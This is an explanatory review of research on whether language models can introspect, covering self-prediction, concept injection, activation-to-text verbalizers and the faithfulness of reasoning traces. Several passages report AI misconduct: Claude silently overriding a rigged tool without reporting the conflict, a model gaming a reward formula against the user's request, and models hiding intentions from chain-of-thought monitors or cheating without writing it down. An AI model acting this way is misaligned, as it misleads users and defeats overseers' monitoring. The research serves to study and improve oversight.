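A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself best without introspecting. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways. They tested 21 models with public weights, including nearly identical models that had the same design but started training from different random weights.

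The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail and calculated which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. They then asked the model which was better English. If a model's replies drew on its own probabilities, they should have matched those probabilities better than they matched a near-identical model's. The researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were. Even within a single model, replies and probabilities were only weakly related, with correlations of at most 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next, had the same result, even for nonsense text with no right answer.

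These models weren't trained to predict their own behavior, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at it before training. The two studies are therefore compatible if models don't normally use information about themselves to make these predictions but can learn to.

Later work that did include such training has still found little advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two inputs called "max" and "min". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the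 other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behavior in their own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the gains Mayne and colleagues measured, because their predictors were not the strongest models available.

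*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain their own and each other's behavior, and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whose behavior it was explaining.

General self-descriptions do no better. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions from nine behavioral tests and asked how they would respond. The models' predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.24. Predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with that behavior at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35.

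### Guessing one's own temperature

Some researchers would call a report introspective even if an outsider could have made it. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that the report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. In their example, a Gemini model wrote a short sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether the model's temperature, which controls how random its sampling is, was high or low.

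Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a person who reads her temperature off a thermometer would also meet this standard. On their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

The researchers repeated the test with two GPT and two Gemini models. The models almost always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none of them beat chance.

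This result is weak evidence about other self-reports, because a model has no record of its temperature, only of the words the program picked.

### Private knowledge of being right

A model may have private information that its reports don't use. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such information in a model's activations rather than its reports. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's activations for the same question.

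Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no general advantage over another model's. But the three main models in the study were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of math problems, so one model's activations could substitute for another's. On questions where only one of two models was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for math.

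A plausible reason is that any capable model can detect that a math problem is hard, while a model's recall of a particular fact depends on its own training. The finding shows that some private information exists, but not that a model would use this information when asked for its confidence.

### Why the results differ

A model can predict its own behavior better than an outside observer only where it has information the observer lacks. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4 percent of the predictable variation in which exam subjects were hard for a model was specific to that model, compared with up to 97 percent for how well it followed policies as an agent. Failing to beat an observer at predicting exam results is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge. The models had no clear advantage on the policy tests either, but they had to make their predictions from only the opening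 of a long interaction, which would be hard for anyone.

The clearest successes involve something the model computes while reading the question, such as its next word. A tendency that shows up only across many situations may not be present in any one forward pass, though training can instill preferences that a model then reports fairly well.

The choice of observer matters too. A near twin has learned almost everything the model has, so if the twin does equally well, both may be drawing on the same kind of internal information. Likewise, two clinicians with the same training might explain each other's diagnoses perfectly, and both could still be reporting rules they had really used. If an observer ties with the self-report, the listener could do without the report, but it could still be grounded in the speaker's internal state. Researchers can test this by changing the model's internal state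 while leaving the text the same, as in concept injection.

An explanation can also predict a model's behavior without describing the mechanism behind it. For example, Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 predicts its answers to other short sums even if it never carried anything. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are therefore a reason to use self-explanations to predict a model's answers to similar questions, but only weak evidence that the explanations describe how the model reached its original answer.

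## Interventions on a model's internal states

A grounded explanation should change when the internal state behind it changes, even if the speaker sees and reads the same things. Testing this in people requires directly changing the activity of a working brain. A few researchers and surgeons came close in the twentieth century by using electrodes on patients who were awake and could talk.

The physiologist José Delgado describes one such patient in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). When Delgado sent a current into one part of the brain, the patient's head turned and the body slowly followed, as if the patient were searching for something. Asked what was going on, the patient once answered "I am looking for my slippers" and another time mentioned a noise. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days, and the patient always treated the movement as intended and gave a sensible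 reason for it. Delgado couldn't tell whether the patient had made up these reasons to fit the movement. The current might instead have caused a hallucination, such as a noise, which the patient then turned to investigate. In that case the reason would have been accurate, though it left out the current.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield got the opposite reaction. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalls making patients' hands move by touching the motor cortex with an electrode. They told him that they hadn't moved the hand and that he had. But they knew that a surgeon was operating on their brains, so they could have inferred the cause without sensing anything unusual about the movement.

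### How concept injection works

Researchers can intervene on a language model in a similar way, far more precisely and as often as they like. Lindsey devised the method at Anthropic, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls it "targeted digital neurosurgery".

To find a pattern that stands for a concept, Lindsey first gives the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The remainder is roughly the part specific to bread.

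He then tells the model, in a new conversation, that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The model replies "Ok". Next comes the question whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Later studies such as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) use much the same script. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the program adds the pattern to the model's activations at the chosen layer:

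new activation = old activation + strength × concept pattern

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could notice this by reading its own text, as anyone else could.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable layer and injection strength. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

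Detection usually failed when the injection was weak. When it was strong, the concept dominated the output, and a model injected with "dust" reported a speck of dust as if it could see one. In one trial where the concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the injection was still shaping its output.

Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, and found that they didn't when he asked unrelated questions whose answer was no. He also considered that injecting a concept such as bread might make a model more likely to talk about bread, and that it might claim to detect a thought because this let it do so. So he told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which allowed it to bring up bread either way. It still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

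The model's answers depended heavily on the explanation at the start of the conversation. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes more often with an injection than without one (42 percent against 20), but only two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the concept. Penfield's patients also knew what to expect, like the model when it was given the explanation. In the prefill experiment, where the model was asked only whether it had meant to say a certain word, an injection led it to say that it had and even to explain why, much as Delgado's patient explained the search for the slippers.

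### A signal that depends on the prompt

In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the probability that a Qwen model would report an earlier injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent when the model received a document on how a model might access its earlier states.

Other results count against the conclusion that the document taught the model how to introspect. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50 percent. With the document, the model scored about 70 percent. It scored 84 percent when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the document and the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient. It also did about as well when the prompt falsely claimed that researchers had retrained its weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

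Signs of the injection were often present when the model didn't report it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities and found that the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that it contains no trace of the injection.

Part of the shift toward "yes" may reflect general uncertainty. Injections hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift for questions about injection was 39.1 points.

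### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's scoring combined two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separated them in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, testing 821 concepts on two very large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

At the best layer for each model, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Both were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen got it right at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9 percent.

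When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, pleasant words for concrete things, the sort that come up when someone asks for any word. They had no connection in meaning to the injected concept, as a guess of "river" for "ocean" would.

Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. When they name the right concept, it may be because the injection is still making them more likely to say the word. Two further tests support this. Stopping the injection before the reply began made Qwen much worse at naming the concept. When the researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model could see the answer, Qwen's naming improved by up to 17.7 points but its detection by only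 up to 11.4.

They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people use general knowledge to fill in what they can't observe. The comparison fits the apple reports well, because a model that says "I detect a thought about an apple" is reporting a real disturbance but confabulating its content.

The finding seems to conflict with one by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. In measurements near the top of the network, the model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection may raise the probability of a concept's name without the model recognizing anything. The list makes this more likely, since with only nine options a small increase in one option's probability is enough for the model to pick it.

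The study's controls also weaken the evidence for detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes about an injection into another model as about one into itself. The study therefore concentrated on layers where Qwen answered yes more often about itself. Even at those layers, under a strong injection, its answers affirmed that it felt it had hands in 29 percent of trials and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. The rate for its own injected thoughts was higher than either, so some detection remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

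### Injected thoughts and odd prompts

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents its own internal state rather than merely reacting to it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be reliable and would depend on its internal state, but few people would call it introspective.

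Some experiments fail even the first condition. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels just as well. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be predicted from the input words, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

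Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the injected pattern. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something about this is unusual" were always true or false together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They did not alter the activations, but added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to that concept.

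Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result. When they could choose only between an injected thought and no injection, they often called the gaslight trials injections. This may not be a mistake, because the prompt pushed them toward a concept and no better option was available. But they failed even when they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

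Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Delgado's patient was aware of moving and was wrong only about what caused the movement.

### What the injection experiments still support

The most recent review, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), is also skeptical. It reports replications on a wide range of models and calls the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection, including whether a model's trained identity leads it to deny having mental states. He thinks these factors generally undermine the case for introspection, although a definite answer isn't yet possible. Outsiders can't examine the internals of the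 most promising models, so he puts the burden on the companies to show that theirs are different.

None of these critics could inject anything into Claude, so their results show how a model *could* pass Lindsey's test without much self-knowledge, but not that Opus 4.1 did so. Three findings from the original experiment remain hard to explain away. Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought when there was none. The text gave it no clue as to which trials contained an injection. And it reported the thought before writing the word, so it wasn't inferring the thought from its own output. At least some of its reports therefore depended on its internal state, which makes them grounded in the sense used for self-explanations.

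It is less clear what the models were reporting. Naming the injected concept correctly is weaker evidence than it looks, because an injection that makes a model say "bread" would also produce the right name after a "yes" that reflected no knowledge of the concept. Lindsey allows that a model may recognize only some property of a thought, such as that it doesn't fit the context. For introspection, he requires a model to represent its state as its own, but says he hasn't shown this directly.

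He also tried random patterns in place of concepts. Opus 4.1 detected these in only 9 of 100 trials, although they were much stronger than the concept patterns that had worked best. Detection therefore depends on more than a pattern's strength, and it seems to work better for patterns that represent concepts.

A successful reply can be partly grounded and still include invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey thinks the wording of the prompt probably suggested these details, and the experiment can't confirm them.

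Even a perfect score would not settle the main question about self-explanations. A correct report of a thought about bread identifies a state in the model, but not what that state did. When users ask "why did you choose D?", they want to know which of the many things the model represented led it to choose D.

### Does an explanation reuse the computation behind the answer?

In Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the false expert opinion, the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The computation that produces the explanation may not use information about the expert, or it may use that information without stating it. The text looks the same either way, so he examined the activations.

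He always had the model explain answer X and changed only which wrong option the expert had named. If the explanation draws on the expert's opinion, changing the model's internal record of that opinion should change the probabilities of the explanation's first word. He looked for three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept for such a claim, each with its own control.

One kind is concentration, in which a few components of the network carry most of the expert's effect on the explanation. Those components may be how the effect reaches the explanation, but some components matter for almost any text. The components he identified carried 1.85 times as much of the effect as randomly chosen ones of the same type, below the threshold of 2 he had set in advance, and the effect was small compared with the noise.

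In another intervention, transplantation, he copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation's word probabilities by 0.194 on his scale, but states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. The first shift is therefore weak evidence of a link between the answer and the explanation, since almost any state from another run would apparently have had an effect, whatever information it contained about the expert.

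The evidence that looked strongest was a pattern in the activations that revealed which option the expert had named. In three models, this pattern accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation Eftekharizadeh was trying to predict. The activations contained the information, but the explanation may not have used it. To test this, he edited the pattern at the position where the model gives its answer, either erasing it or replacing it with the pattern for the other option. He then measured how far the explanation's word probabilities moved toward what they would be if the expert really had named the other option.

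| Model | Largest resolved effect, as a share of really changing the expert's choice | Result of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | Nothing to compare |
| Qwen3-8B | About 0.01% | Failed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Failed: a scrambled pattern did most of the same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 0.05% | Passed on replacement, with larger edits than the controls |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was tiny but statistically clear, and much larger than that of a random pattern with similar statistical properties. Eftekharizadeh also built a pattern by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. This pattern could carry no consistent information about the expert's choice, yet it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from the procedure, leaving roughly a tenth of a percent that might have come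 from the expert's opinion. The control is demanding but imperfect, because the scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

Llama-3.2-1B met the standard he had set beforehand when he replaced the pattern, but not when he erased it. He reports this as a pass but doubts that it means much. The edits with the real pattern were about three times as large as those with the scrambled one and about twelve times as large as those with the random one, so their size may explain the difference in results. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the model may have responded to the disagreement.

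These failures leave access to the expert's opinion "not established", but they do not show that it is absent. Eftekharizadeh edited one pattern at one position and one layer. He picked the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read, which in at least three of the four models was layer 2 or 3, close to the words of the prompt. The explanation may draw on a later layer or on a more complicated form of the same information. It may also bypass the edited position, because the sentence about the expert remains in the conversation and its stored keys and values are unchanged.

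Other experiments show that such a link can exist. Models that accurately reported preferences instilled by training shared more components between choosing and reporting than models that reported them badly. But these experiments studied lasting preferences in larger models. Nobody has yet shown, with controls this strict, that a model's explanation of a particular answer reuses what produced the answer.

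### Putting activations into words

Researchers can try to translate a model's activations into text instead of asking the model for an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone.

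Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't train the verbalizer on right answers. As Anthropic explains, they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The finished systems for three Claude models reached fractions of 0.6 to 0.8.

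This goal alone wouldn't produce readable English, since a private code would work just as well. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of ordinary text, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The resulting descriptions don't seem to hide a code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

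The descriptions can reveal information that the model leaves out of its answers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude gave the user 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had gone back to that answer.

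The verbalizer's explanations also contain a good deal of invention. Given a passage about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Such errors usually stay close to the topic, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details, especially themes that recur across neighboring words. Readers can check claims about the passage against the passage itself, but they have no text to consult for claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

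### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the criterion itself. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a description that distinguishes it from others, but the description doesn't have to be true or say what the activation does. Similarly, a street address identifies a house without saying who lives there.

One of the original findings supports them. As training went on, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. However, the descriptions became better at conveying some facts the researchers already knew, such as user traits implied by the text. The criterion seems to reward descriptions much more reliably for being on the right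 subject than for being true.

Šekrst and Geld contrast an autoencoder's descriptions with the Dallas experiment, where researchers swapped the "Texas" pattern and a wrong explanation would have led to a failed prediction. An autoencoder's description is checked only by another copy of the model, which was trained alongside the copy that wrote it.

Researchers can test a description of a model's internal state by editing the description, changing the state to match, and checking whether the output changes. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the next line then ended in "mouse" or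 "house". The description had therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, though the edit didn't steer it reliably.

Such a test can leave the interpretation open. In another case, Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. When the description was edited to say that even numbers were penalized, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may simply have acted like a new instruction. The state might be a belief, a record of the task or a leaning toward certain numbers, and the edit would have the same effect on all three.

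They make the same point about tests of whether a model suspects it is being evaluated. Descriptions mention evaluation more often in test scenarios than in real conversations, and less often when researchers make the scenarios more realistic, so some internal state tracks the difference. But a state that tracked only how artificial the prompt looked would produce the same results, and it would hardly count as a suspicion.

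The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly as hypotheses and check them by other means. In the case of the rigged tool, they traced which internal features had contributed to the answer. They found one feature for numbers ending in 91, from Claude's own calculation, and another for the tool's 92. The description had correctly identified the stored answer, but the trace was needed to show that this answer had more influence than the tool's.

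## Reports made during the task and reports made afterwards

Most people who want to know why a model gave an answer cannot inspect its activations, so they have to rely on what it wrote, either in its reasoning trace before the answer or in an explanation afterwards. Similarly, psychologists who study problem solving can ask people to talk while they work or to describe the work once they have finished.

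### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) assume that people can report only what they have attended to. What they are attending to sits in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and some of it passes into long-term memory. A person who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will at some point attend to 315, the product of 7 and 45, so she can report it. She can't report how she added 3 and 4, because the 7 comes straight from memory without any step she could notice. With enough practice, people stop attending to the steps of longer procedures too.

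In the 1993 edition of their book *Protocol Analysis*, Ericsson and Simon don't count explaining as thinking aloud. On this account, someone who thinks aloud says whatever is already on her mind. If her thoughts are in words, saying them should change nothing. If she is thinking in shapes or pictures, finding words may slow her down, but her thinking should follow much the same course. Asking her for reasons makes her look for information she would otherwise have ignored, so it can change how she solves the problem.

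In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, solved it in fewer moves than people who didn't, and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up, people who thought of reasons without saying them also needed fewer moves. Looking for reasons apparently helped them, whether or not they spoke.

Reports made afterwards depend on memory. Right after a short task, some of the information is still in short-term memory. After dozens of trials, someone asked "How did you do these tasks?" may generalize from the few she remembers, redo one and describe that, or say how people ought to do them. The wording of the question also matters. A yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may be a guess, so it is stronger evidence that she remembers X if she brings it up herself while describing what she tried.

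Researchers should trust a report most when a person describes something she attended to on a particular occasion, and does so during the task or immediately afterwards. They should ask for the report with an open question and should not ask her about causes.

Ericsson and Simon argue that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed broke these conditions. In one, the experimenter said "I noticed that you took more shock than average" and asked why. A participant could answer that with a theory, without consulting her memory. In others, people had to say how they would have reacted to a different version of a story. Ericsson and Simon don't dispute the findings, but say that people had to infer their answers because they had never attended to the information they were asked for.

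This is a good defense of thinking aloud but not of everyday self-explanation, because an ordinary "why?" often comes late and asks for a cause, which breaks the same conditions. Thinking aloud would probably not have helped the shoppers in the stocking study explain their choices either, if they never noticed the stockings' position.

People's later reports can omit even information they attended to. In a 1931 study by Norman Maier, people received a hint while solving a problem that required a pendulum. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, but those who said it had come to them in a single step didn't.

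Reports made during a task can match behavior very closely. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But people may follow a rule because they have just stated it, so this agreement doesn't prove that they would have used the same rule without stating it.

### Does talking change the thinking?

Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis to test whether thinking aloud changes how well people perform a task. Double and Birney (2019) report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that people who only voiced their thoughts performed about as well as people who worked in silence, while people who also had to explain themselves performed better. Ericsson and Simon had predicted both results.

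Double and Birney describe an exception to the average, an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a test with visual patterns, by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. It didn't help younger adults, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that such exceptions are hard to predict. They gave 24 students four kinds of problems. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers. By Ericsson and Simon's criteria, thinking aloud shouldn't have affected accuracy on the gambles, because they involve numbers that people can easily say. It could have affected accuracy on Raven's matrices, because people have to turn pictures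 into words, but accuracy on them didn't change significantly. Russo and colleagues advise researchers to include a group that works silently in every study rather than rely on the theory.

Students also solved problems silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards. Those who saw only their own answer while reporting made 4.6 statements about each Raven's problem, compared with 17.7 from students who thought aloud, so they had apparently forgotten a great deal within moments. On the addition problems, students who saw the numbers again while reporting made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 from students who thought aloud. Some of those who saw the numbers again had probably redone the sum and reported the new steps as memories. But some of the extra statements may have been true, since people who think aloud also leave things out.

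A model that explains an answer is usually in the same position as the students who saw the numbers again, because the question is still in the conversation.

### The double role of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud because it comes before the answer and often contains false starts. But Ericsson and Simon's case for thinking aloud assumes that the person would have had the same thoughts in silence. A model may compute something quite different without a trace, because it also uses the trace as working memory.

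A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can carry out one after another. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. A model can add the squares of the legs to get 169, take the square root to get 13, and add the three sides to get 30. Once it has written "169", the next forward pass receives that number as input and has all its layers available for the next step. The model can therefore complete a longer chain of steps than would fit in one pass, just as people use paper to do long division.

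The text in a model's trace can thus help cause its answer, but the trace may omit other causes, since later passes can also retrieve results that the model never wrote down. Similarly, a student's written work may show 169 without showing that she had already looked up the answer at the back of the book.

A trace that influences the answer may therefore still fall short of Barez and colleagues' standard for a faithful explanation. Many researchers assume more than this evidence supports. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7 percent based their methods or safety claims on the assumption that traces describe the model's reasoning. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

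### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much answers depend on traces by editing the traces. The triangle problem can illustrate their three main edits:

- **Cutting the trace short.** A researcher stops the model after "169" and asks for the answer. If the model still says 30, it didn't need to write the remaining steps.
- **Inserting an error.** The researcher changes the third side from 13 to 16. A model that relies on the text should now answer 33. If it answers 30, it must have found the correct length some other way.
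- **Paraphrasing.** The researcher rewords the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the model may have been using something in the wording that a reader would not notice.

Lanham's team found that how much a model's answers depended on its trace varied widely from task to task. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the trace, probably because more capable models can solve more of the questions without writing anything down.

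A model can also depart from its own unedited trace. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model gives the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one. A careful reader can spot this kind of failure without access to the model's internals.

These tests are easier to interpret when the answer changes than when it stays the same. A model that gives the same answer after an error is inserted into its trace may have ignored the trace, or read it closely enough to notice the mistake. Likewise, a model that answers correctly from half a trace may have completed the essential reasoning in that half rather than ignored the trace.

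When the answer changes, the trace affects it, but the trace may still be incomplete. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, some traces affected the answer without mentioning the hint.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish traces that rationalize an answer from traces that carry out the computation. They repeated earlier experiments in which models had concealed what they were doing, but made the bad behavior hard enough that the models had to write out steps to do it. The models then revealed this behavior in their traces. They could learn to hide their intentions only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor.

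The best reason to take traces seriously is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the necessary steps. A later model may be able to do the same tasks without a trace, so researchers have to test each new model again. Even a model that writes out every step of a plan may not state why it adopted the plan.

### Testing a reason given afterwards

A researcher can't learn what caused an answer by editing an explanation that came after it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, instead edited the material the explanation was about. The candidates were possible answers to factual questions, each with a short profile. After choosing one, a model had to name a candidate it had ruled out and say what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then supplied the missing information and asked the question again in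 a new conversation.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out a third film on the list, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010. This was false, but the model's only stated objection had been that the information was missing. The model then chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer.

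Most choices didn't change so neatly. The table compares the two kinds of added sentence on the same questions, counting only the cases where just one of them made the model choose the rival.

| Test | Only the missing fact worked | Only the unrelated sentence worked |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options (about 380 questions) | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options (about 310) | 10 | 6 |
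| The first three models, six options (about 550) | 32 | 15 |

Only the result in the first row remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons. The strongest effect in the study did not involve the stated reason. With six options, there were 36 cases in which an unrelated sentence drew the model toward the rival it had named but not toward an option it hadn't mentioned. The reverse happened in only 9 cases. The rival may simply have been the model's second choice, which almost any disturbance could make its first.

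The sentences that supplied the missing fact also read more naturally than the unrelated ones, and the result in the first row was weaker among the pairs most closely matched in naturalness. Rastogi acknowledges that even a perfect result would not have settled the main question. A model might reject a film because of its title and still respond to a date added later.

A simpler check in the pilot study casts more doubt on the explanations. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained what the model said was missing. This share was almost the same whether the model volunteered the complaint or gave it on request. Asking for a reason raised the share of questions on which a model gave a complaint from 20.8 to 72.5 percent.

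### Two reports from the same model

Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction test on the Qwen 3 models, using the models' reasoning traces in place of their explanations to the user. The traces also improved the predictions, but the explanations improved them more for every model.

They suggest two reasons. The model was prompted to explain its decision, so its explanation focused on the details it treated as important, while the trace had no such focus. The traces were also 5.4 times as long, averaging 722 words compared with 135 for the explanations, so the predictor may have had trouble finding the relevant details.

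But a text that is better for predicting ordinary answers may be worse for detecting a hidden influence, because the details that make a trace harder to use can include the one that reveals the influence. For example, someone who read only DeepSeek-R1's visible answer to the medical question would have missed the argument for option B in its trace.

Two reports from the same person can differ in a similar way. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) compared what students said while treating a simulated patient with what they said afterwards. They mostly reasoned forward from what they observed during the simulation, but backward from the outcome in the later discussion, where hindsight bias was more prominent. The study concludes that later reports can reveal biases that are hard to observe during the task. That may be true of some biases, but hindsight bias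 could also have arisen in the discussion, since the students by then knew how the case had turned out.

### When a trace becomes presentation

Being observed can change what people report. Ericsson and Simon mention a creativity test in which people gave noticeably different responses in writing than aloud, apparently because writing led them to evaluate and censor their ideas. Russo and colleagues suspect that their students did better on the gambles partly because they knew others would hear their mistakes.

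Training can have a much stronger effect on a model's trace. If developers reward only correct answers, training favors whatever text helps the model reach them. That text may omit a great deal, but the model isn't rewarded for making it look good. If the reward also depends on how the trace reads, training favors traces that the grader scores highly. A model penalized for writing "I'll cheat on this test" may learn to cheat without writing it.

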